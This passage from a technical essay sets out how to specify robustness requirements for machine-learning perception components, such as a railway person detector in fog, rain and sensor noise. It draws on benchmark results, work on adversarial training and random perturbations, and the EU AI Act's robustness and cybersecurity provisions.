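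The second fog is as foreseeable as the first, and an operator may see it every November. But training cannot make the component reliably detect a person whom the camera has barely recorded. A requirement to detect people at 60 metres in that fog would either fail every component that reports only what it detects or pass one that reports people at random. The requirement should instead be that the train slows down or stops.

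The same formula gives the speed. Suppose tests show that the component needs at least 20% of the original contrast. It can then detect people up to a distance of

d = V × ln(5) / 3.912 ≈ 0.41 V,

which is 82 metres when visibility is 200 metres and about 21 metres when it is 50. A train travelling at speed v, with a delay t before braking and a deceleration a, stops within

v t + v² / (2a).

With a delay of 1 second and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, a train travelling at 36 km/h needs 60 metres to stop. To stop within 21 metres, it must travel at about 20 km/h. The component must therefore detect people at 60 metres when visibility is at least 150 metres, and in thicker fog the train must slow down enough to stop within 0.41 times the visibility.

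The second part works only if something other than the person detector measures the fog. A visibility sensor could do this, or the train could check the contrast of signal posts whose distance is known from a map.

The contrast threshold and people's clothing can both shift the limit considerably. Meteorologists often define visibility with a threshold of 5% instead of 2%, which changes the constant to about 2.996. A fog with a visibility of 200 metres at the 2% threshold has a visibility of only 153 metres at 5%, so a requirement must state the threshold. The 2% definition also assumes a black object against a bright sky. A person whose clothing gives only 30% contrast with the ballast drops to 2% at 0.69 of the nominal visibility V, so testers need people in dull clothing as well as in reflective vests.

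### How large a drop to accept

Once the amplitude is fixed, somebody has to set a threshold for how much performance the component may lose within it. The ISO/IEC draft bases this threshold on the task, the domain, the use case and existing good practice, but gives no formula for turning them into a number. Developers who don't set a threshold at the start of a project must define one during design, taking into account the component's baseline performance.

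One way to make the threshold reflect likelihood and severity, as Schnitzer and colleagues want, is to give the whole railway a budget B for additional misses. Let qᵢ be the share of operating time in condition i, sᵢ a weight for the severity of a miss there, and δᵢ the tolerated drop in recall. The requirement is then

q₁s₁δ₁ + q₂s₂δ₂ + … ≤ B.

In this invented example, the budget is 0.3 percentage points, and each condition receives a third of it.

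| Condition | Share of time | Severity weight | Tolerated drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain up to 10 mm an hour | 10% | 1 | 1 point |
| Fog with visibility of 150 to 400 m | 2% | 1 | 5 points |
| Droplet on the lens | 1% | 5 | 2 points |

The droplet has a higher weight because it can spoil many images in a row. It therefore gets a stricter limit than fog, even though the droplet is rarer.

The budget allows too large a drop in very rare conditions. A condition present 0.05% of the time, with a weight of 1, would get a tolerated drop of 200 points, so the component could miss everyone. A requirement therefore needs an upper limit on the drop in any single condition, whatever the budget allows. The severity weights are also hard to justify. ISO 26262 sorts injuries into classes, from none to fatal, but the class numbers only give an order, so they can't justify treating a miss in one condition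 as five times as bad as a miss in another. Somebody has to make that judgement and record the reasons.

The bearing estimator shows why amplitude and tolerance need separate justifications. In ForMuLA, the network's output is used for maintenance on the ground, but *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* also mentions informing pilots about the health of components during flight. The noise would be similar in both uses if the sensor were the same. An estimate that is 50 hours too long may do little harm if mechanics inspect the bearing well before the end of its estimated life, but it may do much more if a crew relies on it to continue a flight.

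### Perturbations in combination

A component can withstand two perturbations separately and fail when they occur together. Take the fog that leaves 31% of the contrast at 60 metres, and a film of dirt on the lens that leaves 50%. The component needs 20%, so it passes both tests. Together, they leave

0.31 × 0.50 ≈ 15%,

and the component fails. With the dirty lens, it can detect people at 60 metres only if visibility is at least 256 metres, compared with 146 metres for a clean one. The limit for fog therefore has to depend on the state of the lens, or the railway has to clean the lens before it gets that dirty.

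How often fog and a dirty or misted lens occur together also matters. If there is fog 2% of the time and the lens is dirty or misted 3% of the time, and the two are independent, they coincide 0.06% of the time. But the damp air that brings fog may also mist the lens. If it does so in half of all foggy hours, the two coincide 1% of the time, about 17 times as often. Separate records of fog and lens condition can't show how often they coincide.

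Scher and Trügler found that relationships between the perturbations of different inputs can affect estimates of robustness. They compared perturbations in which each input varied independently with perturbations in which the inputs varied together, keeping the total variance the same. The estimates changed for a dataset on iris flowers but hardly changed for a dataset of radar measurements of the ionosphere. So it isn't safe to assume in advance that these relationships will or won't matter.

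Separate limits also help avoid requirements that no system could meet. Shahbeigi and colleagues propose a usage grid whose last row combines a vehicle impact, a misplaced sensor, contaminants, severe obstruction and a severe scratch with altered vehicle dynamics. For such a row, as for the thick fog, requiring the vehicle to stop would make more sense than requiring it to find pedestrians.

### ImageNet-C and what followed

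Many published claims about robustness are based on sizes of input change that nobody derived from the conditions where the system would be used. The best-known source of these sizes is ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced in 2019. They applied 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur, snow and fog, to the ImageNet photographs, each at five levels of severity. The benchmark gave researchers a common test for comparing models and showed that models that scored well on the original images could do badly on altered ones. Its severity levels did not represent the conditions on any particular road or railway.

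ImageNet-C's noise can be much stronger than the noise a real system must tolerate. The standard deviation of its Gaussian noise ranges from 0.08 to 0.38 of the full brightness scale, or about 20 to 97 levels, while the ageing railway camera in the earlier example reached 6. A poor result even at the weakest severity would therefore reveal little about how a system performs with that camera at dusk. The benchmark's fog is a random cloudy pattern that covers near and distant objects alike, so it doesn't correspond to a visibility in metres and can't be used in the calculation above.

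ImageNet-C's usual score also weights all five severity levels equally. If a model's error rates at the five levels are 10%, 15%, 20%, 30% and 50%, their plain average is 25%. On a line where those levels make up 70%, 20%, 7%, 2% and 1% of the bad weather, the model's average error in bad weather would be 12.5%.

Later benchmarks are closer to physical conditions. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (2022), by Oğuzhan Fatih Kar and colleagues, uses the depth of each part of a scene, so its fog becomes thicker with distance. *ACDC* (2021), by Christos Sakaridis and colleagues, contains 4,006 real driving images taken in fog, rain, snow or at night, along with images of the same places in normal conditions. Its images are categorized by condition, but a requirement must also specify the visibility or the rate of rain.

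Some recent benchmarks use an image generator. In one from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a network steers a taxiing aircraft using generated camera images. The tests vary the aircraft's sideways position and heading, which engineers can measure on a real taxiway. They also vary two of the generator's internal variables from −0.8 to 0.8 to represent changes in the environment. Those variables have no physical unit, so an engineer can't tell whether 0.8 corresponds to a passing cloud or a thunderstorm.

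### Whether simulated rain and blur represent the real thing

The ISO/IEC draft calls for added noise to represent perturbations that can realistically occur in the system's environment, such as power-line noise in a heart recording. A simulated perturbation can have the right amplitude and still affect the component differently from the real one.

In an early study, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Rohan Taori and colleagues tested 204 models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to artificial changes often carried over little or not at all to natural ones. But their natural changes were mostly video frames and new photographs from other sources, which differ from the original images in many ways besides weather or blur.

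A more direct comparison gave better support for simulation. For *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2021), Hendrycks and colleagues collected 1,000 photographs with real blur. Training methods that reduced errors on ImageNet-C's artificial blur also reduced them on the real blur. The two results are compatible, because artificial blur can be a fair substitute for real blur without predicting how a model will perform with a different camera or in a different country. But the comparison didn't show that a given amount of artificial blur causes as many errors as the same amount of real blur, and a requirement with a numerical limit needs that evidence.

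Rain is harder to simulate, because drops in the air, drops on the lens, wet surfaces and dark clouds all change the image. *Rain Rendering for Evaluating and Improving Robustness to Bad Weather* (2020), by Maxime Tremblay and colleagues, describes a method that uses a physical model of falling drops to add rain at a specified rate. People rated its images up to 73% more realistic than those from earlier methods. These ratings are encouraging but limited evidence, because people may overlook details that affect a model, such as the exact texture of the streaks, and may object to others that don't.

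A railway can test whether simulated rain affects its own component as real rain does. Engineers place a dummy at 200 known positions along a track and photograph each one in dry weather with a fixed camera. They photograph the same positions again in real rain, measure the rainfall rate, and add simulated rain at that rate to the dry images. If the component misses 18 dummies in each set of rainy images, the miss rates agree at 9%. But if only 6 of the missed positions are the same, the simulation is causing different failures. Real rain may hide dummies behind drops on the lens, while the simulated streaks hide the distant ones. In that case, training the component on the simulated images would target the distant dummies rather than those hidden by drops.

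Simulated rain is easiest to check against real rain at the low intensities that matter least. A crew can record plenty of light rain in a few weeks but may wait years for the heaviest rain in the requirement, so the simulation has to cover intensities at which nobody has checked it. Spraying water in front of the camera can fill part of the gap, although a sprinkler doesn't reproduce the dark sky or the wet landscape behind the dummy.

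## Why the requirement stops at realistic changes

If a railway requires its camera component to withstand only the rain, fog and noise that occur on its line, it leaves out many other changes, including some that would make the component miss people. The argument for accepting this has three premises:

1. No useful model withstands every change to its input.
2. Each added requirement costs accuracy, money or testing effort.
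3. A change that never occurs in use adds no risk.

On this argument, a requirement that goes beyond realistic changes is unnecessary, because meeting it costs something and doesn't make the railway safer.

### Why there has to be a limit

An unrestricted change can turn any image into any other, so a component that was robust to every change would have to give all images the same output.

Even a limited demand for stability can be impossible to meet. If a component correctly gives different answers for two images x and y, it can be stable at both only up to a size of

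c ≤ ½ ‖x − y‖,

because otherwise the image halfway between them would need both answers. Erasing the distant person in the earlier example changed the image by an ℓ2 distance of 600, so c can be at most 300. Brightening the whole image by 10 levels changed it by 14,400. No component that gets both images right can be stable under all changes of that size.

This proves that there must be a limit, but not where it lies. The proof doesn't apply to a requirement restricted to semantically insignificant changes, because erasing the person is not such a change. A component could in principle withstand every harmless change that leaves the person recognisable, including changes that never occur on the line. The case for stopping at realistic changes therefore rests on cost and risk.

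### What it costs to withstand more

Much of the evidence on lost accuracy comes from adversarial training. At each step, a program alters the training images to mislead the current model, then adjusts the model to get the altered images right.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, compared this with three other ways of training the same network on the small photographs of CIFAR-10: ordinary training, training with added random noise whose standard deviation was up to a tenth of the brightness scale, and AutoAugment, which applied a varied mixture of image transformations that a program had selected to raise accuracy on unaltered images. They tested the networks on 15 corruptions at five severities.

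| Accuracy on | Ordinary training | Training with noise | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise (grain) | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 79.1% | 82.1% | 88.4% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Low contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| All 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 86.1% |

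Training with noise made the model much better on grainy images but lowered its score on foggy images by 18 points. Adversarial training had a similar effect and also lowered its score on unaltered images by 9 points. A railway with a good sensor and foggy mornings would be worse off with either method.

Average accuracy can hide such losses. Adversarial training raised average accuracy over the 15 corruptions by almost 4 points. But Yin and colleagues also report a relative measure, which divides a model's error under each corruption by the ordinary model's error and then averages the ratios. By that measure, adversarial training made the model 8% worse. Error on brightened images rose from 5% to 13%, a ratio of about 2.6, while error on one type of noise fell from 46% to 31%, which lowers the ratio only to about 0.7.

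Yin and colleagues explain the trade-off by spatial frequency. Grain is high-frequency because it changes brightness abruptly from one pixel to the next, while fog and low contrast are low-frequency because they change it gradually over large areas. Training with noise teaches a model to rely less on fine detail and more on broad patterns, which fog disturbs. To check this, they added noise restricted to the lowest frequencies. The ordinary model made less than half as many errors as the models trained with noise or adversarial changes. With high-frequency noise, the ordinary model did far worse than both.

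Another of their experiments shows that the explanation is incomplete. They trained a model on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as the benchmark's fog, and its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. Developers therefore can't assume that training on something statistically similar to fog will help with fog.

These results are old, and the images were tiny. A later result suggests that adversarial training still reduces accuracy on unaltered images, but by less than before. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Brian Bartoldson and colleagues trained a large model with many artificially generated images. It correctly classified about 94% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 74% of images that an attack had altered by up to 8 of 255 levels per colour value. Ordinary models exceed 99% on the unaltered images, so the robust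 model was still about 5 percentage points less accurate on them. The comparison with 2019 is rough because the newer model used far more computing power and data.

Testing also becomes more expensive, since each separate limit needs its own large sample of images. More requirements also mean more chances to reject a good component by bad luck. If each test wrongly fails a good component 5% of the time, and the results are independent, then 20 tests will wrongly reject it with a probability of

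1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Developers can make each test more reliable, but that takes still more images.

Requirements against computed changes are particularly hard to check, since a component may pass only because the tester's attack was weak. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) counts 18 proposed defences that later work found less robust than first reported. It also points out that if a component appears to do better against an attacker with more freedom, that attacker must have missed something, because they could have copied the more restricted attacker.

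### Whether robustness itself causes the cost

The loss of accuracy could come from the training methods rather than from robustness. Results with AutoAugment support this explanation. It improved accuracy on unaltered images and on every corruption except coarse pixels, where it lost about 2.5 points. Yin and colleagues had removed brightness and contrast changes from its transformations because the test included them, so the gain on low-contrast images didn't come from training on that exact change. On the larger ImageNet photographs, training with noise cut accuracy in fog from 57% to 47%, while AutoAugment raised it to 65%.

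Other work on spatial frequency also suggests that training against a narrow set of changes moves a model's weakness elsewhere, while training on varied changes can reduce it overall. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) describes how training against fine-grained changes also lowers accuracy on unaltered images, because the model discards useful detail. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) reports that adding wave patterns of many frequencies to an already varied training mixture made a model less vulnerable across the whole frequency range.

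A mathematical example shows that some of the cost can be unavoidable. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues imagine inputs with one strong clue, which is right with probability p, and many weak clues that are individually almost useless but together nearly always right. A small change to each weak clue is enough to reverse what they indicate together. If a classifier is right on a share 1 − δ of ordinary inputs, its accuracy under such changes can be at most

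δ × p / (1 − p).

If the strong clue is right 95% of the time (p = 0.95), a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs (δ = 0.01) can be at most 19% accurate under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong clue withstands the attack and is 95% accurate, so robustness here lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs by 4 points, whatever the training method.

It is unclear how closely real images resemble this example. They do contain fragile clues, as Yin and colleagues showed by training models that were over 50% accurate on ImageNet using only fine detail that people can barely see. But in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues found that the distances between differently labelled images in four collections were more than twice the size of the changes researchers usually test. By the halfway argument above, a classifier can therefore be both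 accurate and stable on those images, although training methods may fail to find it. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, still treat the question as open and cite research on both sides.

For realistic changes, the loss of accuracy looks small. Yin and colleagues also trained models on about a dozen corruptions at once, and these models averaged 95.5% accuracy on unaltered images, less than a point below models trained the ordinary way. Amplitude probably matters a great deal. Training with noise of up to a tenth of the brightness scale lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, and the ageing railway camera's noise, at 6 levels of 255, is about a quarter as strong as that maximum. The premise that robustness lowers accuracy is therefore strongest for requirements against computed changes and for very large amplitudes. The main expense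 of covering one more kind of ordinary weather is likely to be data and testing.

AutoAugment also shows that unrealistic changes can be useful in training. Many of its transformations would never occur on a railway, yet they helped the model in simulated fog. Developers can train on any changes that help, but the requirement covers only those that will occur when the component is in use.

### Random noise and computed changes

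The risk from all possible changes is, in simplified form,

risk = Σ P(c) × P(failure | c) × harm, summed over all changes c.

A change that never occurs has P(c) = 0 and adds nothing to the risk, even if the component always fails under it. Deciding which changes have a probability near zero is hard. Adversarial examples make it harder because they can be much smaller than the noise that a component withstands every day.

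Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, compared adversarial changes with random ones. For each correctly classified image, they searched along one computed direction for the smallest change that led to a wrong answer. If they found one, they tried 2,000 random changes of up to 2, 5 or 10 times that size and recorded whether any caused an error. The first three rows below are medians over tasks with two possible answers, such as aeroplane or automobile. The ImageNet rows use two existing models with 1,000 possible answers.

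| Test images | Accuracy | Computed change succeeds | Any random change succeeds, 2 times the size | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.8% | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion items | 99.4% | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 98.5% | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 70.8% | 94.2% | not computed | not computed | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 66.5% | 97.1% | not computed | not computed | 1.4% |

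The random columns cover only images for which a computed change had succeeded. They also overstate how often a single random change succeeds, because an image counts if even one of 2,000 attempts causes an error. *Can we certify adversarial robustness for classifiers learning high dimensional data?* (Sutton, 2024) gives two examples. Noise that changed the pixels in an image of an aeroplane by up to 0.3 times the brightness scale caused 4 errors in 2,000 attempts. Noise of up to 1.6 times the scale caused only 83 errors for an image of a cat.

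The explanation is geometrical. A boundary separates the images that a model classifies as "cat" from those it classifies as "aeroplane". A computed change goes straight towards that boundary. A random change spreads its length over as many directions as the image has values, so with n values, typically only about 1/√n of the length points towards the boundary. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the fraction is roughly 1/55. For an ImageNet image in these tests, which has 150,528 values, it is about 1/388. This fits the much lower rates for ImageNet in the last column, although those models also differ in other ways.

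For a flat boundary at distance ε, the chance that a random change of length up to r crosses it is at most

½ (1 − (ε/r)²)^(n/2).

For CIFAR-10 and r = 10ε, the bound is about one in ten million per attempt. Over 2,000 attempts, about 0.02% of images should fail, but Sutton and colleagues observed 40.6%. Real boundaries are not flat, and the search covered only one direction, so it may have missed closer errors. If the boundary were half as far away, the bound would rise to about 1% per attempt, which is more than enough to explain the result. The theory correctly predicts that random changes are much less dangerous than computed ones, but engineers shouldn't use it to calculate a failure rate.

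Sutton and colleagues also show that a gap between classes, which engineers want, can make random testing a poor way to find vulnerability to computed changes. In a simplified model where the two classes touch, random changes keep causing errors however many values an input has. With a gap between them, the chance that a random change causes an error shrinks exponentially with the number of values, but almost every input remains vulnerable to a computed change slightly larger than the gap.

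Training with random noise didn't solve the problem either. It barely reduced vulnerability to computed changes and caused a large drop in accuracy. The noise in these experiments ranged up to the full brightness scale, so the drop is weak evidence of how training with the slight noise of a real sensor would affect accuracy.

Random noise can still provide a guarantee if the component uses it differently. In randomized smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues analysed in 2019, a program makes many noisy copies of an image, runs the model on each and returns the most common answer. If one answer wins by a large enough margin, a theorem guarantees that it stays the same under every change up to a certain size. Sutton and colleagues object that finding a single error with random samples can take exponentially many attempts. This objection is strong against searching for weaknesses with noise,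 but weaker against smoothing, which guarantees the majority answer and doesn't need to find the original model's errors. But the guarantee was modest. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy for changes with an ℓ2 norm below 0.5, or about a third of a brightness level if the change is spread evenly over the image.

### What this means for accidents

For changes that arise by chance, the results support the premise that an adversarial example which never occurs adds no risk. Suppose that altering 3,600 of the railway image's 2,073,600 pixels by one level each, in exactly the right pattern, would make the component miss a person. This change has an ℓ2 norm of √3,600 = 60. The camera's own noise, with a standard deviation of 6 levels per pixel, has a norm 144 times as large, about 6 × 1,440 = 8,640. But the noise typically moves the image by only 6 in the one dangerous direction.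 Moving it by 60 would take a deviation of ten standard deviations, which has a probability of less than 10⁻²³ per image. A hundred trains that each record ten images a second for 6,570 hours a year would produce about 24 billion images annually, so this accident would never happen in practice.

The calculation assumes independent noise in every pixel and only one dangerous direction. If very many directions were equally dangerous, the total probability could be much higher, so the component still needs tests with realistic noise.

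Most natural changes are also far less random than sensor noise. Fog, blur and droplets alter neighbouring pixels together, so they can move an image a long way in a few directions. Yin and colleagues found that adding a regular wave pattern to ImageNet photographs could reduce accuracy to below 10%, although people could still see what the photographs showed. If the images had the usual 224 by 224 pixels, the typical change to a pixel value was about 27 out of 255 levels. The lamps that put dark bands across the railway camera's image could produce a similar pattern without anyone intending to mislead the system. A component that withstands 2,000 samples of random noise may therefore still fail under flickering lamps.

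A worst-case test is also a poor substitute for realistic tests, because the closest error need not be a likely one, as Scher and Trügler found. Adversarial training made Yin and colleagues' model harder to mislead with computed changes, but it also made the model perform worse in fog. To guard against accidents, engineers need the probability form of the requirement, with a realistic distribution of changes.

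### When someone makes the improbable happen

The main objection is that an attacker can deliberately produce changes that would almost never occur by chance. The pattern with a probability below 10⁻²³ can appear in every image if someone computes it and can add it to the images. P(c) then depends on whether someone has the motive, skill and access to mount an attack, and sensor measurements provide no information about that.

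Attacks also differ from accidents in how they spread. A droplet affects one train, but a method that works against one component may work against every train with that component. Sutton and colleagues prove that in their simplified model, a change computed for one image will usually also work on others of the same class. Researchers have observed such universal changes in real networks. An operator therefore can't treat attacks on different trains as independent events, as it might treat droplets.

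The objection doesn't defeat the argument, because a change that an attacker produces where the system is used is as realistic as any other. A change that chance would never produce may still occur. The premise about risk should therefore exclude only changes that neither chance nor a plausible attacker will bring about.

Which attacks are plausible depends on what the attacker needs to achieve. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish attackers by the inputs they can use:

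| Limit on the attacker | Example |
|---|---|
| The change must be invisible | No convincing example in 2018 |
| The content must survive | An illegal broadcast that has to evade a copyright filter but remain watchable |
| The input must not arouse suspicion | A disguise that has to pass both a camera and a guard |
| The input must carry a certain payload | An unwanted advertisement sent by email |
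| No limit | An attempt to unlock a stolen phone |

Most research on defences at the time assumed an attacker who starts with a given image and may make only tiny changes. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product that such an attacker would threaten and found no convincing example. Filters for email and broadcasts did face attackers every day, but those attackers were free to make large, obvious changes. Deliberate evasion is a normal operating condition for such a filter, so a requirement that left it out would miss much of the filter's purpose.

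Gilmer and colleagues' best-known example is a self-driving car that must detect stop signs. An attacker who wants the car to miss a sign can cover it or knock it over, which needs no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Signs also fall over in the wind, so the car must cope with missing signs anyway. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that a detector is better if it resists invisible changes but performs worse on ordinary signs. That loss could be large, since Yin and colleagues later found a drop of 9 points on unaltered images.

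Requiring a component to withstand changes up to a fixed size also gives less protection against an attacker than against weather. A component that withstands 25 millimetres of rain an hour is safe from rain if rain on the line never exceeds that rate. But if a component withstands every pixel change of up to 8 levels, an attacker can change pixels by 9 or attack in some other way. The requirement helps only if something else, such as a guard or an alarm, prevents the attacker from making larger changes.

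If a train stops when its camera lens is covered, a crude attack causes a delay, but a subtle one could cause a collision. Gilmer and colleagues accept that attackers may benefit from less noticeable changes because they can keep using them for longer. Their economic argument is therefore strongest for systems that respond to crude and subtle attacks in the same way. As a railway gets better at detecting obvious interference, subtle attacks make up more of the remaining risk.

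*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US workshop that Rajeev Alur organised, observes that many methods for robustness assume narrow, artificial attacks. It contrasts the small pixel changes these methods assume in vision with practical changes caused by rain, fog or people altering the scene.

### Three ways to handle attacks

For their driverless regional train, Schnitzer and colleagues exclude both computed pixel changes and misleading patterns placed in the scene. They judge the likelihood of such attacks to be negligible in their risk analysis, and they argue that the benefit of testing and training against them is "still questionable even among academia".

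The likelihood argument is the right kind, but it is hard to assess because they publish no figures or description of possible attackers. It also groups together two very different cases, changing the pixels, which requires access to the train's equipment, and holding up a placard, which anyone beside the line can do. The academic argument is weaker. In the work they cite for it, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner built stronger attacks and used them to defeat a defence that had looked effective. Their result gives grounds to distrust untested defences, which hardly justifies stopping the tests.

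Experts in safety, AI and the railway must approve the exclusion, but security experts need not. A safety engineer can estimate how often a lens gets dirty, but judging who might attack a train, and how, requires different knowledge.

The ISO/IEC draft takes a broader view of robustness, stating that "In-domain robustness includes adversarial robustness". Since the draft leaves developers to specify the perturbations, the most natural reading is that resistance to attacks is one kind of robustness, and that each project decides whether it needs to demonstrate it. A railway could then exclude attacks with a documented justification, so the sentence need not contradict the train case. The draft would be clearer if it said so, because an assessor could also read the sentence as making adversarial tests compulsory for every system.

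Nolte and colleagues explain that the robustness requirement in Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act covers unintentional errors and faults, while the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15(5) covers deliberate attempts by unauthorised third parties to exploit weaknesses. Article 15(5) lists adversarial examples among the attacks that technical measures must address where appropriate. A provider can therefore leave attacks out of its robustness requirement, but must still address them under cybersecurity.

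The Act also requires a high-risk system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, whereas measures against attacks must be appropriate to the circumstances and risks. Nolte and colleagues infer that the standard for robustness is slightly stricter, because providers have more control over unintentional causes than over attackers. But no provider controls fog. A better reason may be that fog doesn't adapt to the component, so a good test result stays valid as long as the conditions don't change.

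The requirement in Article 15(4) to be "as resilient as possible" is compatible with stopping at realistic changes. It concerns errors that "may occur" in the system or its environment, and other parts of the Act allow an acceptable remaining risk and a balance between requirements. The phrase puts more pressure on providers to reduce errors within the realistic range. A company that could cheaply halve its component's errors in ordinary rain would find it hard to argue that one that barely passed was as resilient as possible.

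Separating changes by intention can be awkward for testers. If stripes painted on a signal post make the component miss a person beside it, the failure falls under robustness when a bored teenager painted them, but under cybersecurity when someone painted them to mislead the component. The camera records the same pixels either way, so safety and security teams need to share their test results. Otherwise, each may assume that the other has tested for the stripes.

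According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has given providers more time by postponing the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system. For trains, the details will depend on the sector's technical rules.

An exclusion like the one for the regional train can also go out of date. An attack may become more likely if the operator publishes the component's design, a cheap tool for computing misleading patterns appears, or someone successfully attacks a similar train. A railway that leaves attacks out of its robustness requirement should record which of these events would make it reconsider, and who is responsible for noticing them.

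## What a list of foreseen changes misses, and how to weigh the two errors

A railway that tests its camera component on every perturbation in its list will still run trains in conditions that nobody listed. If the component fails in use under a perturbation that no requirement covered, that is a missed failure. Adding to the list reduces missed failures but makes the opposite error, an unnecessary requirement, more likely. How long the list should be depends partly on how much engineers can infer about unlisted perturbations from a good result on the listed ones.

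### How far a good result carries over

Models that are more accurate on ordinary images tend to be more accurate on unfamiliar ones too, so a higher score on unfamiliar images doesn't prove that training for robustness worked. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori and colleagues corrected for this with a measure they named effective robustness:

ρ = a₂ − β(a₁),

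where a₁ is a model's accuracy on ordinary images, a₂ is its accuracy on unfamiliar ones, and β(a₁) is the a₂ that one would expect from an ordinarily trained model with the same a₁. Suppose ordinary models that score 80% on the old photographs typically score 65% on new ones. A model that scores 80% and 66% has then gained one point. Their finding that robustness to artificial changes often failed to carry over to natural ones rests on this measure. Training on larger and more varied collections helped in several cases but left much of the gap.

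Taori and colleagues also looked for the two artificial changes whose results correlated best with those of each natural change. A railway could do the same with its own recordings to learn which easy-to-run tests help predict performance in weather it can't stage.

When someone computes changes to mislead a model, better performance on the listed change can even accompany worse performance on others. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained 48 models against eight kinds of attack. To score a model against an attack, they added up its accuracy at six strengths, divided by the total of the best accuracies achieved by training against that attack, and multiplied by 100. A model that scores 100 does as well as if its developers had known the attack in advance.

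The table shows models trained against attacks that can change every pixel by up to a stated number of brightness levels out of 255. The last column averages results over six other attacks, including warped images and computed patterns of fog and snow.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Score on pixel changes | Average score on six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
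| Against changes of up to 4 levels | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| Up to 16 levels | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| Up to 32 levels | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training against small pixel changes tripled the average score on the other attacks. But enlarging those changes from 4 to 16 levels raised the score on the listed attack by 17 points and lowered the average on the others by 5. Someone who saw only the third column would have chosen the model that did worse on the other attacks. The effect depends on the attack used in training. Models trained against changes of limited ℓ2 norm reached 50.7 on the other attacks and kept almost all of that when the training changes doubled in size.

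These scores overstate the danger from weather, because a program had adjusted the fog and snow to cause errors. Random versions of the same patterns had very little effect on the models.

More recent models have seen a much wider range of images, and Fanfei Li and colleagues point out in *LAION-C* (2025) that enormous web image collections already contain blur and compression errors. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore mean that a model copes well with unfamiliar changes, or only that these changes are no longer unfamiliar. To distinguish between these explanations, they designed six distortions that rarely occur on the web, such as images rebuilt as mosaics of other images. The distortions were difficult for the models of the time, including GPT-4o and Gemini, but the best models matched or outperformed the best human participants.

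That result is much more encouraging than those of 2019 and 2020, but it doesn't show how a railway's own component will behave, because a small detector trained on images of track has not had the same varied training. *Science of Safe AI* still listed robustness to threats absent from training as a pressing need in 2025.

### When the listed test becomes the target

Developers will work towards the tests they know they have to pass. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "specification overfitting" for cases where a system improves on a specified metric in a way that harms its main task or the broader goal behind the metric. The models in the table fit this description, since those trained on larger pixel changes lost both ordinary accuracy and robustness to other attacks.

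Roth and colleagues surveyed 74 papers from 2018 to mid-2023 that measured a property such as robustness or fairness in addition to accuracy. In 62 of them, the researchers also tried to improve that property, but only 48 papers examined how this affected other metrics. In 59, the researchers gave no advice on how developers should use the measurements.

The EU's AI Act adds a legal incentive to comply with harmonised European standards, because the law presumes that a system that does so meets the corresponding requirement, though others can rebut the presumption. According to Roth and colleagues, this approach assumes that every requirement has an accurate metric and that changing a system to pass a test won't harm its overall performance. The second assumption is weaker, because a company whose component fails a test in simulated rain has a strong reason to train on simulated rain until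 it passes, and the standard may not require anyone to check how this affected performance in fog.

A test can become less reliable even when nobody trains on it, if a team uses it to pick the best of many versions. Suppose a team builds 20 versions of the railway component, each of which misses 5% of people in rain, and tests them on 1,000 rainy images. If their errors are independent, the best version will typically appear to miss only about 3.7%. It would pass a requirement of at most 4%, even though its actual miss rate is 5%.

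An assessor can reduce both problems by keeping some perturbations and images secret, much as Kang and colleagues advise researchers not to train on their six test attacks. But once developers learn that their component failed under flickering lamps, for example, they will train on flickering lamps, and the assessor will need a new secret test. Schnitzer and colleagues also warn that, for their driverless train, fixed thresholds for a single component can create false confidence. They want safety, AI and railway experts to judge the evidence together.

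### Glare on the road and dim light in the clinic

Missed failures can come from ordinary conditions. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which drives the car while a person supervises. In mid-2021, Tesla began replacing a combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone. It also added software to detect when the cameras' view has deteriorated and warn the driver.

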